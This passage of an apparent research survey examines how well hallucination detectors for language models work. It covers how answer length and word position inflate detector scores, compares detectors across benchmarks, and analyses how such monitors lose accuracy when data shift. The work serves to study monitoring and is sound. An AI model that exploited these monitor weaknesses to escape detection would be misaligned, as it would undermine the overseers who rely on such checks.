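If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.9, a score with a true AUROC of 0.80 has a measured AUROC of 0.74. Every score's AUROC moves toward 0.5 by the same factor, so with enough data their ranking stays the same. But if the grader is more likely to mark a correct answer wrong when it is long, this bias raises the measured AUROC of scores that rise with length and lowers it for scores that fall with length, and more data doesn't correct it.

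### Length compared with the detectors

A better grader doesn't remove length from the picture, because wrong answers may really be longer. Janiak and colleagues therefore compared the detectors with three simple statistics: the length of one answer, the average length of the ten sampled answers, and the standard deviation of those ten lengths. These are the average AUROCs over the three question sets, with a language model as the grader and sample questions in the prompt:

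| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Effective rank | 0.678 | 0.697 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Spread of the ten lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |

On Mistral, EigenScore uses ten answers and their hidden states but predicts errors only as well as the length of a single answer does. Semantic entropy beats all three length statistics on both models, but only by about 0.02. That comparison slightly favours length, because the best length statistic on Llama is the worst on Mistral, and choosing the right one for each model requires labels.

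EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral. Assuming a linear relationship, length alone accounts for about 80% of the variation in the score on Mistral. This is probably partly because EigenScore depends so heavily on exact repeats when answers are short. Ten attempts at a one-word answer often match exactly, but ten attempts at a twelve-word sentence rarely do, even if they all mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, had lower correlations with length, at 0.44 on Llama and 0.63 on Mistral. Perplexity's correlation was 0.84 on Llama but −0.42 on Mistral, so the effect of length on a score can reverse between models.

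Length may predict hallucinations on Llama partly because this study counts refusals as hallucinations. With sample questions in the prompt, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions and 924 of the 4,150 SQuAD questions. A refusal is usually a full sentence, such as "I don't have enough information to answer this question", while the sample answers are only a word or two. Length could therefore detect refusals without detecting any false statements. But refusals can't explain the results on Mistral, which refused only 11 of 3,842 TriviaQA questions, yet length still had an AUROC of 0.73 on that dataset.

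Santilli and colleagues found length less useful. They tested eight scores with seven graders on four models and four question sets. Length did well when the grader used word overlap or embedding similarity, but it ranked last when a language model graded the answers. They asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", so the answers probably varied less in length, which would make length a weaker predictor of error. How well length predicts error seems to depend a good deal on how the question asks for the answer.

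### Why attention statistics contain length

Length affects attention statistics for a simple mathematical reason. The $i$-th token in a text can attend to $i$ tokens, itself included, and its weights must add up to 1. If it divides its attention equally, it gives itself

$$a_{ii} = \frac{1}{i}$$

so later tokens attend less to themselves, whatever the text is about. LLM-Check's attention score adds up the logarithms of these weights. Averaging over the $m$ tokens doesn't remove the effect of length, because

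$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln\frac{1}{i} = -\frac{\ln(m!)}{m}$$

which is −1.51 for ten tokens and −2.12 for twenty. The prompt counts too, since it comes before the answer and pushes every answer token to a later position.

LapEigvals has a similar problem, because its eigenvalues also depend on tokens' attention to themselves. If each token divided its attention equally, the tenth largest eigenvalue would be −0.024 in a text of 20 tokens and −0.0005 in one of 100. A probe trained on these eigenvalues could learn to estimate length. Real attention heads don't divide their attention equally, so this example illustrates how length can affect the eigenvalues but doesn't measure how much it matters in practice.

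Dahlem and colleagues describe three channels through which length affects a detector: attention, hidden states and output probabilities. In the hidden states, the number of tokens affects the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix. For example, the Marchenko–Pastur range used by EigenTrack depends on the ratio of dimensions to tokens, although EigenTrack's fixed window should limit this effect to answers too short to fill it. Output probabilities are the least affected. Average entropy per token doesn't systematically grow with length, but the highest entropy in an answer does, because a longer answer has more chances for an extreme value.

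Dividing a statistic by a power of the length doesn't reliably remove its dependence on length. One spectral statistic of GPT-2 had a correlation of 0.78 with length, and dividing it by the square root of the number of tokens changed the correlation to −0.61.

### Comparing answers of equal length

Dahlem and colleagues instead compare answers of similar length. They sort the answers by length into bins of equal size, using enough bins that the score and length are nearly unrelated within each one. They then fit a straight line relating the score to length in each bin and keep only each answer's distance from the line. The length-controlled AUROC is a weighted average over the bins:

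$$\text{AUROC}_{LC} = \sum_b w_b\,\text{AUROC}_b, \qquad w_b = \frac{n_b^{+}\,n_b^{-}}{\sum_{b'} n_{b'}^{+}\,n_{b'}^{-}}$$

where $n_b^{+}$ and $n_b^{-}$ are the numbers of hallucinated and correct answers in bin $b$. In the example with 100 short and 100 long answers, each length forms a bin with an AUROC of 0.5, so the controlled value is 0.5 instead of 0.80.

They applied this to three benchmarks, using the benchmarks' own answers. Before controlling for length, length alone had an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval, 0.74 on MedHallu (medical questions) and 0.56 on TruthfulQA. Controlling for length lowered the detectors' AUROCs by up to 0.28. The typical drop was about 0.09 for hidden-state statistics, and the AUROC of output entropy hardly changed.

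The signal left after controlling for length varied greatly between benchmarks. Dahlem and colleagues measured the second singular value of each attention map and its conductance, which is low when the text can be split into two parts with little attention between them. Summaries of these two measures had length-controlled AUROCs from 0.55 to 0.84 on HaluEval, 0.53 to 0.68 on MedHallu, and 0.53 to 0.61 on TruthfulQA. They used the labels to choose the sign of each score, so no AUROC could fall below 0.5, and values near 0.55 mean little. On HaluEval, five newer models with up to 8 billion parameters had AUROCs from 0.66 to 0.79.

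The signal is strongest on HaluEval, where length and hallucination are most closely linked, which is a little worrying. Only a few percent of the shortest quarter of its answers are hallucinated, compared with about 99% of the longest quarter. Comparisons at equal length therefore depend mostly on medium-length answers, and even a small remaining effect of length could make the signal look stronger than it is.

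The change of sign between benchmarks may also be an effect of length. Hallucinated answers tended to have low conductance on HaluEval and high conductance on MedHallu. Dahlem and colleagues attribute this to two kinds of failure, one in which attention concentrates on too few tokens and one in which it spreads too widely. But hallucinated answers also tend to be longer than correct ones on HaluEval and shorter on MedHallu, so a leftover effect of length would reverse in the same way. A benchmark in which correct and hallucinated answers have the same lengths would help decide between these explanations.

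### A word's position in a caption

Some detectors score individual words instead of whole answers, and for them the corresponding confound is the word's position in the answer. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, Princeton University, 2026) studies models that describe images. The failure to be detected is the mention of an object that isn't in the picture. Six models captioned 5,000 images, and the researchers checked the objects in the captions against human annotations.

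One study compared five detectors that read the model's internal states with a baseline that uses only where in the caption an object's name first appears. Objects named later are more often hallucinated, so the baseline gives them higher scores. Its AUROC averaged 0.80 over the six models, compared with 0.81 for the best internal method. Dividing the position by the caption's length improved the baseline slightly, and on LLaVA-1.5-13B it then beat all five internal methods, with 0.846 against 0.834 for the best. The internal methods had a larger advantage on some newer models, such as Gemma-4-E4B, where the best reached 0.80 and the position baseline about 0.72.

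The two detectors with the highest averages both use attention. SVAR adds up an object word's attention to the image, and PAS adds up its attention to the earlier words of the caption. Because attention weights sum to 1, both scores depend on the word's position in the caption. Suppose the image and the prompt take up 600 tokens and attention is spread evenly across tokens. The 11th token of the caption then gives 1.6% of its attention to the earlier caption, and the 101st gives 14%, whether or not the object is in the picture.

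A correlation with position doesn't prove that a detector depends on position, since real hallucinations also occur late. To test this, Chen, Yang and colleagues took objects mentioned in the fifth sentence of a caption or later, deleted all the sentences before the one with the object, and computed the scores again. This moves the word closer to the start, but it also removes the content of the earlier sentences. So they ran a second version in which they replaced those sentences with text unrelated to the image, which removes the content but leaves the word in about the same place. The difference between the two results shows the effect of position alone.

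On LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for about 98% of the fall in PAS's scores and 93% of the fall in SVAR's. It accounted for 67% for GLSim and 20% for Contextual Lens, which both compare the word's hidden states with the image's. The fifth method, Internal Confidence, uses only the image's representation, so deleting text did not change its scores.

A detector that checks the caption against the picture should fail when the picture is replaced with a blank grey image and the caption and labels stay the same. In this test, Internal Confidence fell to chance or below, and GLSim and Contextual Lens fell to just above chance. SVAR and PAS kept most of their accuracy, so they can't have been relying on the picture very much.

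Position probably predicts hallucinations because models usually describe large, obvious objects first and leave small ones, which are harder to recognise, until later. Chen, Yang and colleagues broke this pattern by asking LLaVA-1.5-13B to describe the least obvious objects first. Hallucinations then came earlier in the captions, and SVAR and PAS dropped to near chance, even on objects the model had also mentioned in its ordinary captions.

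### Length as a symptom of error

Length can still be a legitimate clue. Janiak and colleagues suggest that a model that has started with a mistake may add further detail to keep its answer coherent, and that one mistake can lead to others. In mathematics, a model that can't find a solution may keep trying new approaches. If so, a long answer is a symptom of trouble, and a monitor should take length into account.

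*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) presents good evidence for this view. On MATH-500, a set of math problems, length alone predicted errors with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.93 for each of eight models. The averages were similar for models with and without special training in reasoning (0.872 and 0.878). Grading may still explain some of the link between length and error on some of the study's question sets, because the grader marks a response wrong if it can't match it to one of the offered options, and such responses tend to be longer. Length also transferred worse than the other signals, and its AUROC dropped by 0.08 to 0.22 on questions from other domains.

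Even if length is a real symptom of error, that doesn't justify a complicated statistic that only measures length, because anyone can count tokens without access to the activations. Comparing answers of equal length directly tests whether an activation monitor adds information beyond the token count.

Comparing only answers of equal length can be too strict if the aim is to find out why a score works. Suppose difficult questions cause both longer answers and more mistakes. A statistic that measured difficulty would then predict error partly through length, and the comparison would discard some of its real signal. We can't tell from a drop in AUROC whether the statistic measured difficulty or only the number of tokens.

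We can test whether a statistic measures difficulty or length by padding a correct answer with repetition. Padding makes the question no harder and the answer no less true, so a statistic that measures difficulty should stay about the same, while one that measures length will rise. The captioning study ran a similar test for position by deleting sentences. PAS and SVAR failed that test, and Contextual Lens came closest to passing among the methods whose scores changed. Researchers haven't run an equivalent test on most question-answering statistics, including EigenScore, so we don't know how much of EigenScore's strong correlation with length comes from length itself.

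Some detectors seem to carry information beyond length and position. Chen, Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled data to combine position with the other scores for LLaVA-1.5-13B. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends more than AUROC on how many alarms are false. Guessing would score about 0.23. Adding SVAR and PAS to position brought no improvement, but adding GLSim and Contextual Lens raised the result from 0.53 to 0.61. Internal Confidence raised it to 0.66, and two measures based only on output probabilities raised it to 0.71, even though output probabilities did worst on their own for this model.

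*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) introduces a label-free score for written reasoning that is designed to depend less on length. The score is the product of two measures. The first is the entropy of the model's predictions, averaged over the reasoning because a sum would grow with every token. The second uses only the hidden state at the point where the reasoning ends, and measures how closely it aligns with directions associated with words for doubt and not with words for certainty. Across three reasoning models and four benchmarks, the score outperformed established alternatives both with and without control for length. However, the researchers chose the meaning of the directions in advance, so the result doesn't show that a statistic of uninterpreted activations would do as well.

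## How good are label-free scores when compared on equal terms?

Studies that introduce a new score usually use their own questions, grading rule and competitors, so comparing AUROCs across studies tells us little. Two benchmarks from 2026 compared many detectors directly, and in both, a small classifier trained on labelled answers beat nearly every label-free score. The benchmarks' results differ on how weak the label-free scores are, partly because the same method name often refers to different detectors.

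### Sixteen detectors, one set of answers

For OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues had each model answer every question once and then generate five more answers at random. They gave every detector the same stored answers, hidden states and token probabilities. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers. The four main models were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and the 17 datasets include question answering, summaries, mathematics, code and tool calls.

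The supervised comparison is SAPLMA, a small neural network that takes an answer's final-layer hidden states as input. It trains on graded answers from 60% of each dataset and is tested on another 20%. SAPLMA and EigenScore are compared on equal terms for answers and grading, but only SAPLMA gets labelled examples of the same kind of question.

The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC over the four models.

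| Task | EigenScore | Perplexity | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (8 datasets) | 0.59–0.64 | 0.67–0.76 | 0.74–0.81 |
| Answers from retrieved passages | 0.53–0.56 | 0.62–0.74 | 0.70–0.78 |
| One-sentence summaries | 0.50–0.54 | 0.54–0.64 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Mathematics (2 datasets) | 0.66–0.82 | 0.63–0.78 | 0.75–0.83 |
| Code (2 datasets) | 0.54–0.77 | 0.54–0.68 | 0.60–0.73 |
| Tool calls | 0.61–0.68 | 0.66–0.83 | 0.86–0.93 |

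On question answering, SAPLMA beats perplexity and perplexity beats EigenScore on every model. EigenScore also loses to lexical similarity, which uses only the text of the sampled answers, by 0.07 on Llama-3.2-3B and by less than 0.04 on the others. Li and colleagues also ran seven datasets on the much larger Llama-3.3-70B and found the same order, with averages of 0.63 for EigenScore, 0.72 for perplexity and 0.76 for SAPLMA.

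Labels help most on questions that invite confident mistakes. On TriviaQA, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.91 with Llama-3.1-8B and SAPLMA had 0.92, so labels added almost nothing. On TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions, perplexity had 0.62, EigenScore 0.53 and SAPLMA 0.77. Both label-free scores do poorly when a model confidently repeats a myth. SAPLMA may do better because it detects something about truth, or because it has learned which kinds of question this model tends to get wrong.

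### EigenScore's best and worst results

EigenScore's highest average is 0.82, on mathematics with Qwen3-14B. This is mostly due to its 0.96 on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, where lexical similarity reached 0.98. On the harder GSM8K, EigenScore reached 0.68.

The SVAMP result for Qwen3-14B also seems to rest on five wrong answers. Nearly all the AUROCs reported for that model and dataset are multiples of 1/675, as they would be with 5 wrong and 135 right answers (5 × 135 = 675). The total of 140 also matches the size of the SVAMP test set for Llama-3.2-3B. With so few wrong answers, one more could change the ranking of detectors.

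EigenScore did better on code, where it beat SAPLMA, perplexity and lexical similarity on three of the four models without any training. On Qwen3-14B, though, it fell to 0.54. One of the two code datasets, HumanEval, had only 33 test answers for Llama-3.2-3B. A language model graded the answers by comparing them with reference solutions, which is less reliable than running the code.

On summaries, EigenScore did no better than chance. Its AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.54 look slightly better only because Li and colleagues set each score's direction on the test data, so no AUROC can fall below 0.5 and even a random score would average above it. With 200 test answers, about the number for summaries, a random score would average roughly 0.53, while EigenScore averaged 0.52 over the four models. With only five wrong answers, as on SVAMP, a random score would average about 0.6.

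The rule also hides reversals, since a score that changes direction between datasets gets credit on both. SAPLMA learns its direction in training, so the rule mainly helps the label-free scores, which still do worse than SAPLMA.

HaloScope and CCS, the two methods meant to learn from unlabelled answers, did no better than EigenScore. On question answering, HaloScope scored between 0.57 and 0.61 and CCS between 0.54 and 0.62, even though Li and colleagues used labels to choose HaloScope's settings and CCS's direction. HaloScope's figures need checking because those for the two Llama models are identical to two decimal places on nine of the 17 datasets. Two different models are unlikely to match that often by chance, so at least one set of figures is probably a copying error.

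Training on labels doesn't guarantee a good detector either. ICR Probe, which trains on true labels and combines hidden states with attention maps, scored between 0.58 and 0.61 on question answering. SAPLMA's simpler input worked much better.

### When the answer is in the prompt

*PARALLAX* compares 22 methods on six datasets. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 12 models, but ran all 22 methods only on Llama-3.3-70B. They tested the other 11 models with four methods on two datasets.

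Their main complaint concerns four of the datasets: HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions. In these, the model reads a text containing a correct answer and a hallucinated one, rather than writing the answer to be judged. A detector can then score well by recognising differences in how the two kinds of answer are written, which doesn't measure whether the model was about to make a mistake.

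To measure this, Hussain and Kantarcioglu introduced a baseline called TxtEmb, which never sees the model. It represents each answer as a list of word weights, with more weight for words that are rare elsewhere (a standard method called TF-IDF), and computes

$$s = \cos\big(\text{tfidf}(r_{\text{hal}}),\ \text{tfidf}(r_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

where $r_{\text{hal}}$ is the hallucinated answer and $r_{\text{ref}}$ the reference answer. The cosine is 1 for two texts with the same words and 0 for two texts with none in common. TxtEmb had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

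These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because TxtEmb uses the reference answer. The printed formula omits the answer being judged, so presumably the baseline compares each answer with the reference. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" would then score 1 and "Lyon" would score 0. This separates right from wrong perfectly, but someone without the reference couldn't tell from the word "Lyon" alone that it was wrong. A fairer baseline would use only the question and the model's answer.

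Two other results are better evidence for the same complaint. Dahlem and colleagues found that length alone predicts the labels on HaluEval with an AUROC of 0.96, and measuring length requires no reference. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu retested DRIFT, their own supervised probe, on HaluEval with answers the model wrote itself, its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. High scores on HaluEval with supplied answers are therefore a poor guide to how well a monitor would work in use.

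Supplied answers can also make a method look worse than it is. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, tested EigenScore and supervised probes on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The benchmark supplied one answer at a time, and half of the answers were true. The probes, which read the model's hidden states for the supplied answer, had AUROCs between 0.90 and 1.00, while EigenScore's were between 0.43 and 0.53.

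EigenScore could not have done well in this test, because it does not use the supplied answer. Suppose the question is about the capital of France, and the benchmark supplies "Paris" in one example and "Berlin" in another. The ten samples come from the same prompt in both cases, so the scores differ only by chance, while the labels are opposite. Aiersilan recognises this and attributes the result to the test rather than to EigenScore.

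### Freely generated answers

Hussain and Kantarcioglu give more weight to HaluBench and RAGTruth, which they describe as freely generated. On HaluBench with Llama-3.3-70B, SAPLMA and DRIFT both had an AUROC of 0.91. EigenScore had 0.50, and the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which ranks answers exactly as perplexity does, had 0.56. Over all 12 models, SAPLMA averaged 0.88.

The paper describes the label-free methods as near chance on HaluBench, with AUROCs up to 0.62, but its results table lists MIND and HaloScope at 0.67, which is weak but better than guessing. TxtEmb, which the paper describes as at chance on freely generated answers, scores 0.77 on HaluBench in the same table. This suggests that the wording of the answers helps predict the labels there too, so part of the supervised probes' 0.91 may come from wording.

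The paper's account of RAGTruth is even less consistent. Hussain and Kantarcioglu state several times that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on this dataset, and they call it unsolved. But their table lists 0.39 for PRISM, another supervised probe, and 0.78 for a probe on activation variance. The variance probe samples ten answers, measures how much each activation varies among them, and learns from labels which variances matter. Its score, if correct, is by far the best on the dataset and contradicts the paper's conclusion. If the score is an error, other figures may be wrong too. For example, DRIFT's AUROC on MedHallu is 0.55 in the main table and 0.89 in an appendix.

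On TruthfulQA the variance probe had an AUROC of 0.27, so it tended to rate correct answers as riskier than wrong ones. Hussain and Kantarcioglu explain that the hallucinations in TruthfulQA are myths that the model repeats confidently and with little variation, so low variance goes with error. Reversing the score gives an AUROC of 0.73, the same as DRIFT's.

The explanation fits what happens to EigenScore when a model repeats an error, but it doesn't fit a trained probe. A logistic regression trained on labelled myths should have learned to treat low variance as a sign of error. Another possible explanation is that each question appears twice in the data, once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. If the ten samples depend only on the question, both copies have about the same variances. A probe that memorised the label of one copy would then predict the wrong label for the other,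 which would push the AUROC below 0.5.

Activation probes can detect hallucinations in RAGTruth. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained a logistic regression on 15,090 of its labelled answers and got AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.89 with four models. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used only 500 answers in total. Some of the higher figure comes from mixing answers by different writers. GPT-4 hallucinated in 9% of its answers and Mistral-7B in 56%, so recognising the writer helps a probe predict hallucination. When Rathmayr and colleagues ranked each writer's answers separately with their best model, the average AUROC was 0.86.

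Their paper also shows that the term "freely generated" can mislead. Six models from 2023 wrote the answers in RAGTruth, and human annotators labelled them. Llama-3.3-70B can therefore either read other models' answers or write new ones that the labels don't describe. Either way, ten new samples from Llama-3.3-70B are weak evidence of whether a particular GPT-4 answer was faithful to its source, so EigenScore's 0.50 on RAGTruth may have the same cause as its failure in Aiersilan's test.

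### Why the benchmarks disagree about MIND and EigenScore

Both benchmarks tested Llama-3.3-70B on TruthfulQA, which allows a direct comparison:

| Method | Li and colleagues | Hussain and Kantarcioglu |
|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| HaloScope | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Average log-probability | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| MIND | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| SAPLMA | 0.81 | 0.75 |

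The two largest differences probably arise because Li and colleagues trained both MIND and the semantic entropy probe on true labels, whereas Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained both on the model's own uncertainty. When trained on true labels, MIND is a supervised probe, and it performs similarly to other supervised probes.

The difference in average log-probability probably comes from the answers, because the score involves no training that could explain it. In OpenHalDet the model wrote its own answers, while in *PARALLAX* they came from the dataset, whose wrong answers are meant to sound plausible.

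EigenScore's agreement on TruthfulQA may be a coincidence, since the two benchmarks disagree elsewhere. On HaluEval's questions, for example, EigenScore had 0.79 in OpenHalDet and 0.50 in *PARALLAX*. The versions differ from Chen and colleagues' original in several ways:

| | Chen and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Aiersilan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | middle | last | last |
| Vector for each answer | last token | average over tokens | last token |
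| Answers sampled | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Answer to be judged | the model's own | the model's own | supplied |

The choice of layer probably matters most. The middle layers worked best in Chen and colleagues' tests, so both later studies may understate how well EigenScore works. Li and colleagues also used a temperature of 1.0, while Aiersilan used 0.7.

Aiersilan's covariance formula subtracts the average of all ten vectors, which Chen and colleagues' original formula doesn't do. As a result, every question with ten identical answers gets the same score under Aiersilan's formula, while such questions can have different scores under the original.

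Hussain and Kantarcioglu don't specify the layer. They state in their appendix that they generated all text at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable token. Ten samples would then be identical, and EigenScore would have no disagreement to measure. This would explain why it scored exactly 0.50 on four of the six datasets. But the variance probe also needs samples that differ, and it scored 0.82 on HaluBench, so they can't have used temperature 0 for every method.

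Nobody has yet run EigenScore with its original settings on OpenHalDet's answers. In Janiak and colleagues' re-evaluation, EigenScore did much better on Llama-3.1-8B than in OpenHalDet (0.75 versus 0.62) but still did worse than perplexity.

SAPLMA also varies between papers. *MultiHaluDet* (2026), a study of hallucination detection in several languages, describes it as a classifier on the last token's hidden state at the last layer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu use the last token but choose the layer by cross-validation. On TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1-8B, their version had an AUROC of 0.66, while Aiersilan's similar probe had 0.91. Aiersilan reports the layer that scored best on the test data, which inflates the result, but probably not by 0.25. The way the answers appear in the prompt may account for more of the gap.

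Rathmayr and colleagues measured how much such choices matter for a probe:

- Averaging the hidden states over the whole answer raised the AUROC by at least 0.10 compared with reading the second-to-last token, even when each used its own best layer.
- Reading the last layer instead of a middle one lowered it by 0.05 to 0.08.
- Compressing the hidden states to 512 numbers before training raised it from 0.80 to 0.89 on the largest model. Without compression, the probe had almost memorised its training answers. Stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights, worked just as well.
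- Loading the model at a different numerical precision from the one used in training lowered it by 0.02 to 0.16.

Differences of this size are as large as most gaps between methods in either benchmark. A ranking of methods therefore partly reflects how each one was implemented, and a lead of a few hundredths is little evidence that a method is better.

### What the scores cost

Li and colleagues timed the detectors with Llama-3.2-3B on one GPU. EigenScore took 434 seconds per 100 answers, while perplexity took 4.5 seconds. Nearly all of EigenScore's time was spent generating the extra answers. If a system already samples several answers, for example to choose the most common one, EigenScore and lexical similarity add almost no time.

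The listed time of 5.1 seconds for SAR, which weights the probabilities of sampled answers by their similarity, can't be right as it stands. SAR needs the same five extra answers, and the figure probably leaves out the time to generate them.

SAPLMA runs about as fast as perplexity, but it needs labelled training data. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that about 250 labelled answers brought it close to its best performance on TruthfulQA. In the timing runs, which allowed at most 60 training answers per dataset, SAPLMA averaged only 0.58, compared with 0.77 for perplexity. Those averages are rough because each test set had about 20 answers, but they suggest that perplexity is the better choice until a few hundred labels are available.

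The last table combines these times with the AUROCs on question answering, for the versions in OpenHalDet.

| Method | Type | True labels used to fit it | AUROC, question answering | Seconds per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | activations, label-free | none | 0.59–0.64 | 434 |
| HaloScope | activations, pseudo-labels | to choose settings | 0.57–0.61 | 5 |
| Lexical similarity | text of sampled answers | none | 0.60–0.71 | 435 |
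| Perplexity | output probabilities | none | 0.67–0.76 | 5 |
| Semantic entropy | sampled answers and probabilities | none | 0.59–0.66 | 444 |
| MIND, this version | activations, supervised | yes | 0.75–0.78 | 84 |
| SAPLMA | activations, supervised | yes | 0.74–0.81 | 5 |

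## What happens to these predictors when the data change?

In most tests so far, researchers set up a detector and tested it on the same kind of data. A monitor in use will encounter new topics, new attacks and new ways of answering, and it can then go wrong in four ways, each needing a different repair. All the scores may move up or down, so the old threshold raises too many alarms or too few. The ranking may decay until failures no longer score higher than successes. The polarity may reverse, so that failures score lower. Finally, the reference set may become outdated, so that ordinary inputs look unusual.

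### Threshold drift

Suppose the scores of successes and failures are both normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 for successes and 2 for failures. A threshold of 1.645 gives false alarms on 5% of successes. The table shows what happens if every score then rises or falls by 1.

| Change in all scores | False alarms | Failures caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.4% | 26% | 0.92 |
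| none | 5% | 64% | 0.92 |
| +1 | 26% | 91% | 0.92 |

AUROC depends only on how the scores of failures compare with those of successes, so adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged. An operator would soon notice that false alarms had risen to 26%. Drift in the opposite direction is more dangerous, because the monitor raises fewer alarms while missing three in four failures.

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) measured this kind of drift in a detector that uses one direction in a small model's activations to detect compliance. It fitted the direction and the threshold in each of 20 domains and applied them to the other 19. The average AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.952 within a domain to 0.943 across domains. But thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate gave a median rate of 7% in the new domains, and 26% to 31% at the 95th percentile. If the scores were normally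 distributed, the 95th-percentile rates would correspond to a drift of slightly more than one standard deviation.

Adjusting the predictor to new data takes fairly little work. The operator collects normal examples from the new domain and uses them to reset the threshold, without needing examples of failure. This works only if the predictor still ranks inputs well by their risk of failure. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of object detection with laser scanners, points out that a new threshold makes up for shifted scores, but not for weaker separation between correct and wrong detections or a larger share of wrong ones.

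A threshold can become useless when the failure rate changes, even if the scores don't drift. With the original threshold in the table, 93% of alarms are correct when half of all answers are failures, but only 25% are correct when 2.5% of answers are failures.

*HalluScan* shows how much a change in the failure rate can affect a transfer test. In its data, 93% of the scientific answers were hallucinations, compared with 2.5% of the commonsense answers. It chose thresholds to maximise F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. Thresholds from domains with many hallucinations had an F1 of 0.82 to 0.85 on other such domains and 0.06 on commonsense questions. An alarm that went off for every commonsense answer would have an F1 of 0.05, so the low figure mostly reflects how rare hallucinations were and doesn't show that the detectors ranked those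 answers badly.

### Ranking decay

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) starts from the strong published results on RAGTruth, a dataset that covers answering questions, summarising, and turning structured data into text. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its data-to-text answers, compared with 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries.

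On RAGTruth as a whole, a rule that flags every data-to-text answer and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.71. SAPLMA had 0.70, and ReDeEP, then one of the best detectors, had 0.73. ReDeEP combines attention to the source text with a measure of how much the feedforward layers change the model's predictions. Within each task, its AUROC was only 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on data-to-text. The data-to-text prompts contain JSON, a format for structured data, and a simple probe identified them perfectly from the activations. A detector could therefore do well on the whole dataset by recognising JSON.

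This shortcut doesn't work on SQuAD, where every task is to answer a question about a passage. Dubanowska and colleagues set up five detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, where their AUROCs were close to chance, between 0.48 and 0.55. Transfer from SQuAD to RAGTruth was also close to chance.

Some of those figures may reflect drifting thresholds instead of bad rankings. In six tests within RAGTruth, a classifier that used sparse-autoencoder features flagged every answer, and its reported AUROC was exactly 0.5. When every answer is flagged, an AUROC calculated from the yes-or-no alarms instead of the underlying scores is always 0.5, even if the scores rank the answers well. SAPLMA also flagged every SQuAD answer, but its AUROC was 0.55, so that figure seems to come from the scores themselves. So at least for SAPLMA, the ranking did get worse.

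Other studies found smaller losses. *TriLens* (2026) introduces a probe that uses the logit lens to measure the model's uncertainty at each layer. The paper compares this probe with two others on four benchmarks, training on one and testing on each of the other three. The benchmarks include SQuAD2, HaluEval and TriviaQA. The table also includes SAPLMA's result from Dubanowska and colleagues.

| Detector | Data | AUROC, same dataset | AUROC, new dataset |
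|---|---|---|---|
| TriLens | four benchmarks | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| ICR Probe | four benchmarks | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| SAPLMA | four benchmarks | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| SAPLMA | RAGTruth, then SQuAD | 0.75 | 0.55 |

The last row overstates how well SAPLMA worked before the data changed, because the RAGTruth figure includes the advantage from recognising the task. Within single RAGTruth tasks, its AUROC was only 0.55 to 0.60.

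Probes can also transfer well to one task and poorly to another. Rathmayr and colleagues trained probes on RAGTruth and tested them on HaluEval. The AUROCs were 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue, and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. RAGTruth contains no dialogue, which might explain the dialogue result. But it does contain summaries, and AUROC still fell by 0.10 to 0.17 on those. The success on question answering is hard to interpret, because answer length alone is almost enough to predict HaluEval's labels.

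Probes can also transfer better in one direction than the other. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations. Those trained on long texts worked well on short answers, but those trained on short answers did not do as well on long texts. A team that tests its monitor only on trivia questions could therefore miss failures on long texts.

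### Why a direction stops working

A simple model explains how a ranking can decay. Suppose the average hidden state of failures differs from that of successes by $d$ standard deviations along some direction, and the hidden states vary equally in all directions. A probe learns this direction. In a new dataset, the difference is equally large but points in another direction, at an angle $\theta$ to the old one. The probe's AUROC on the new data is

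$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d\cos\theta}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. With $d = 2$, the AUROC is 0.92 if the directions match and 0.76 if their cosine is 0.5. If the cosine is 0.1, so the directions are nearly perpendicular, the AUROC is 0.56. The new dataset could still be just as easy for a probe trained on it.

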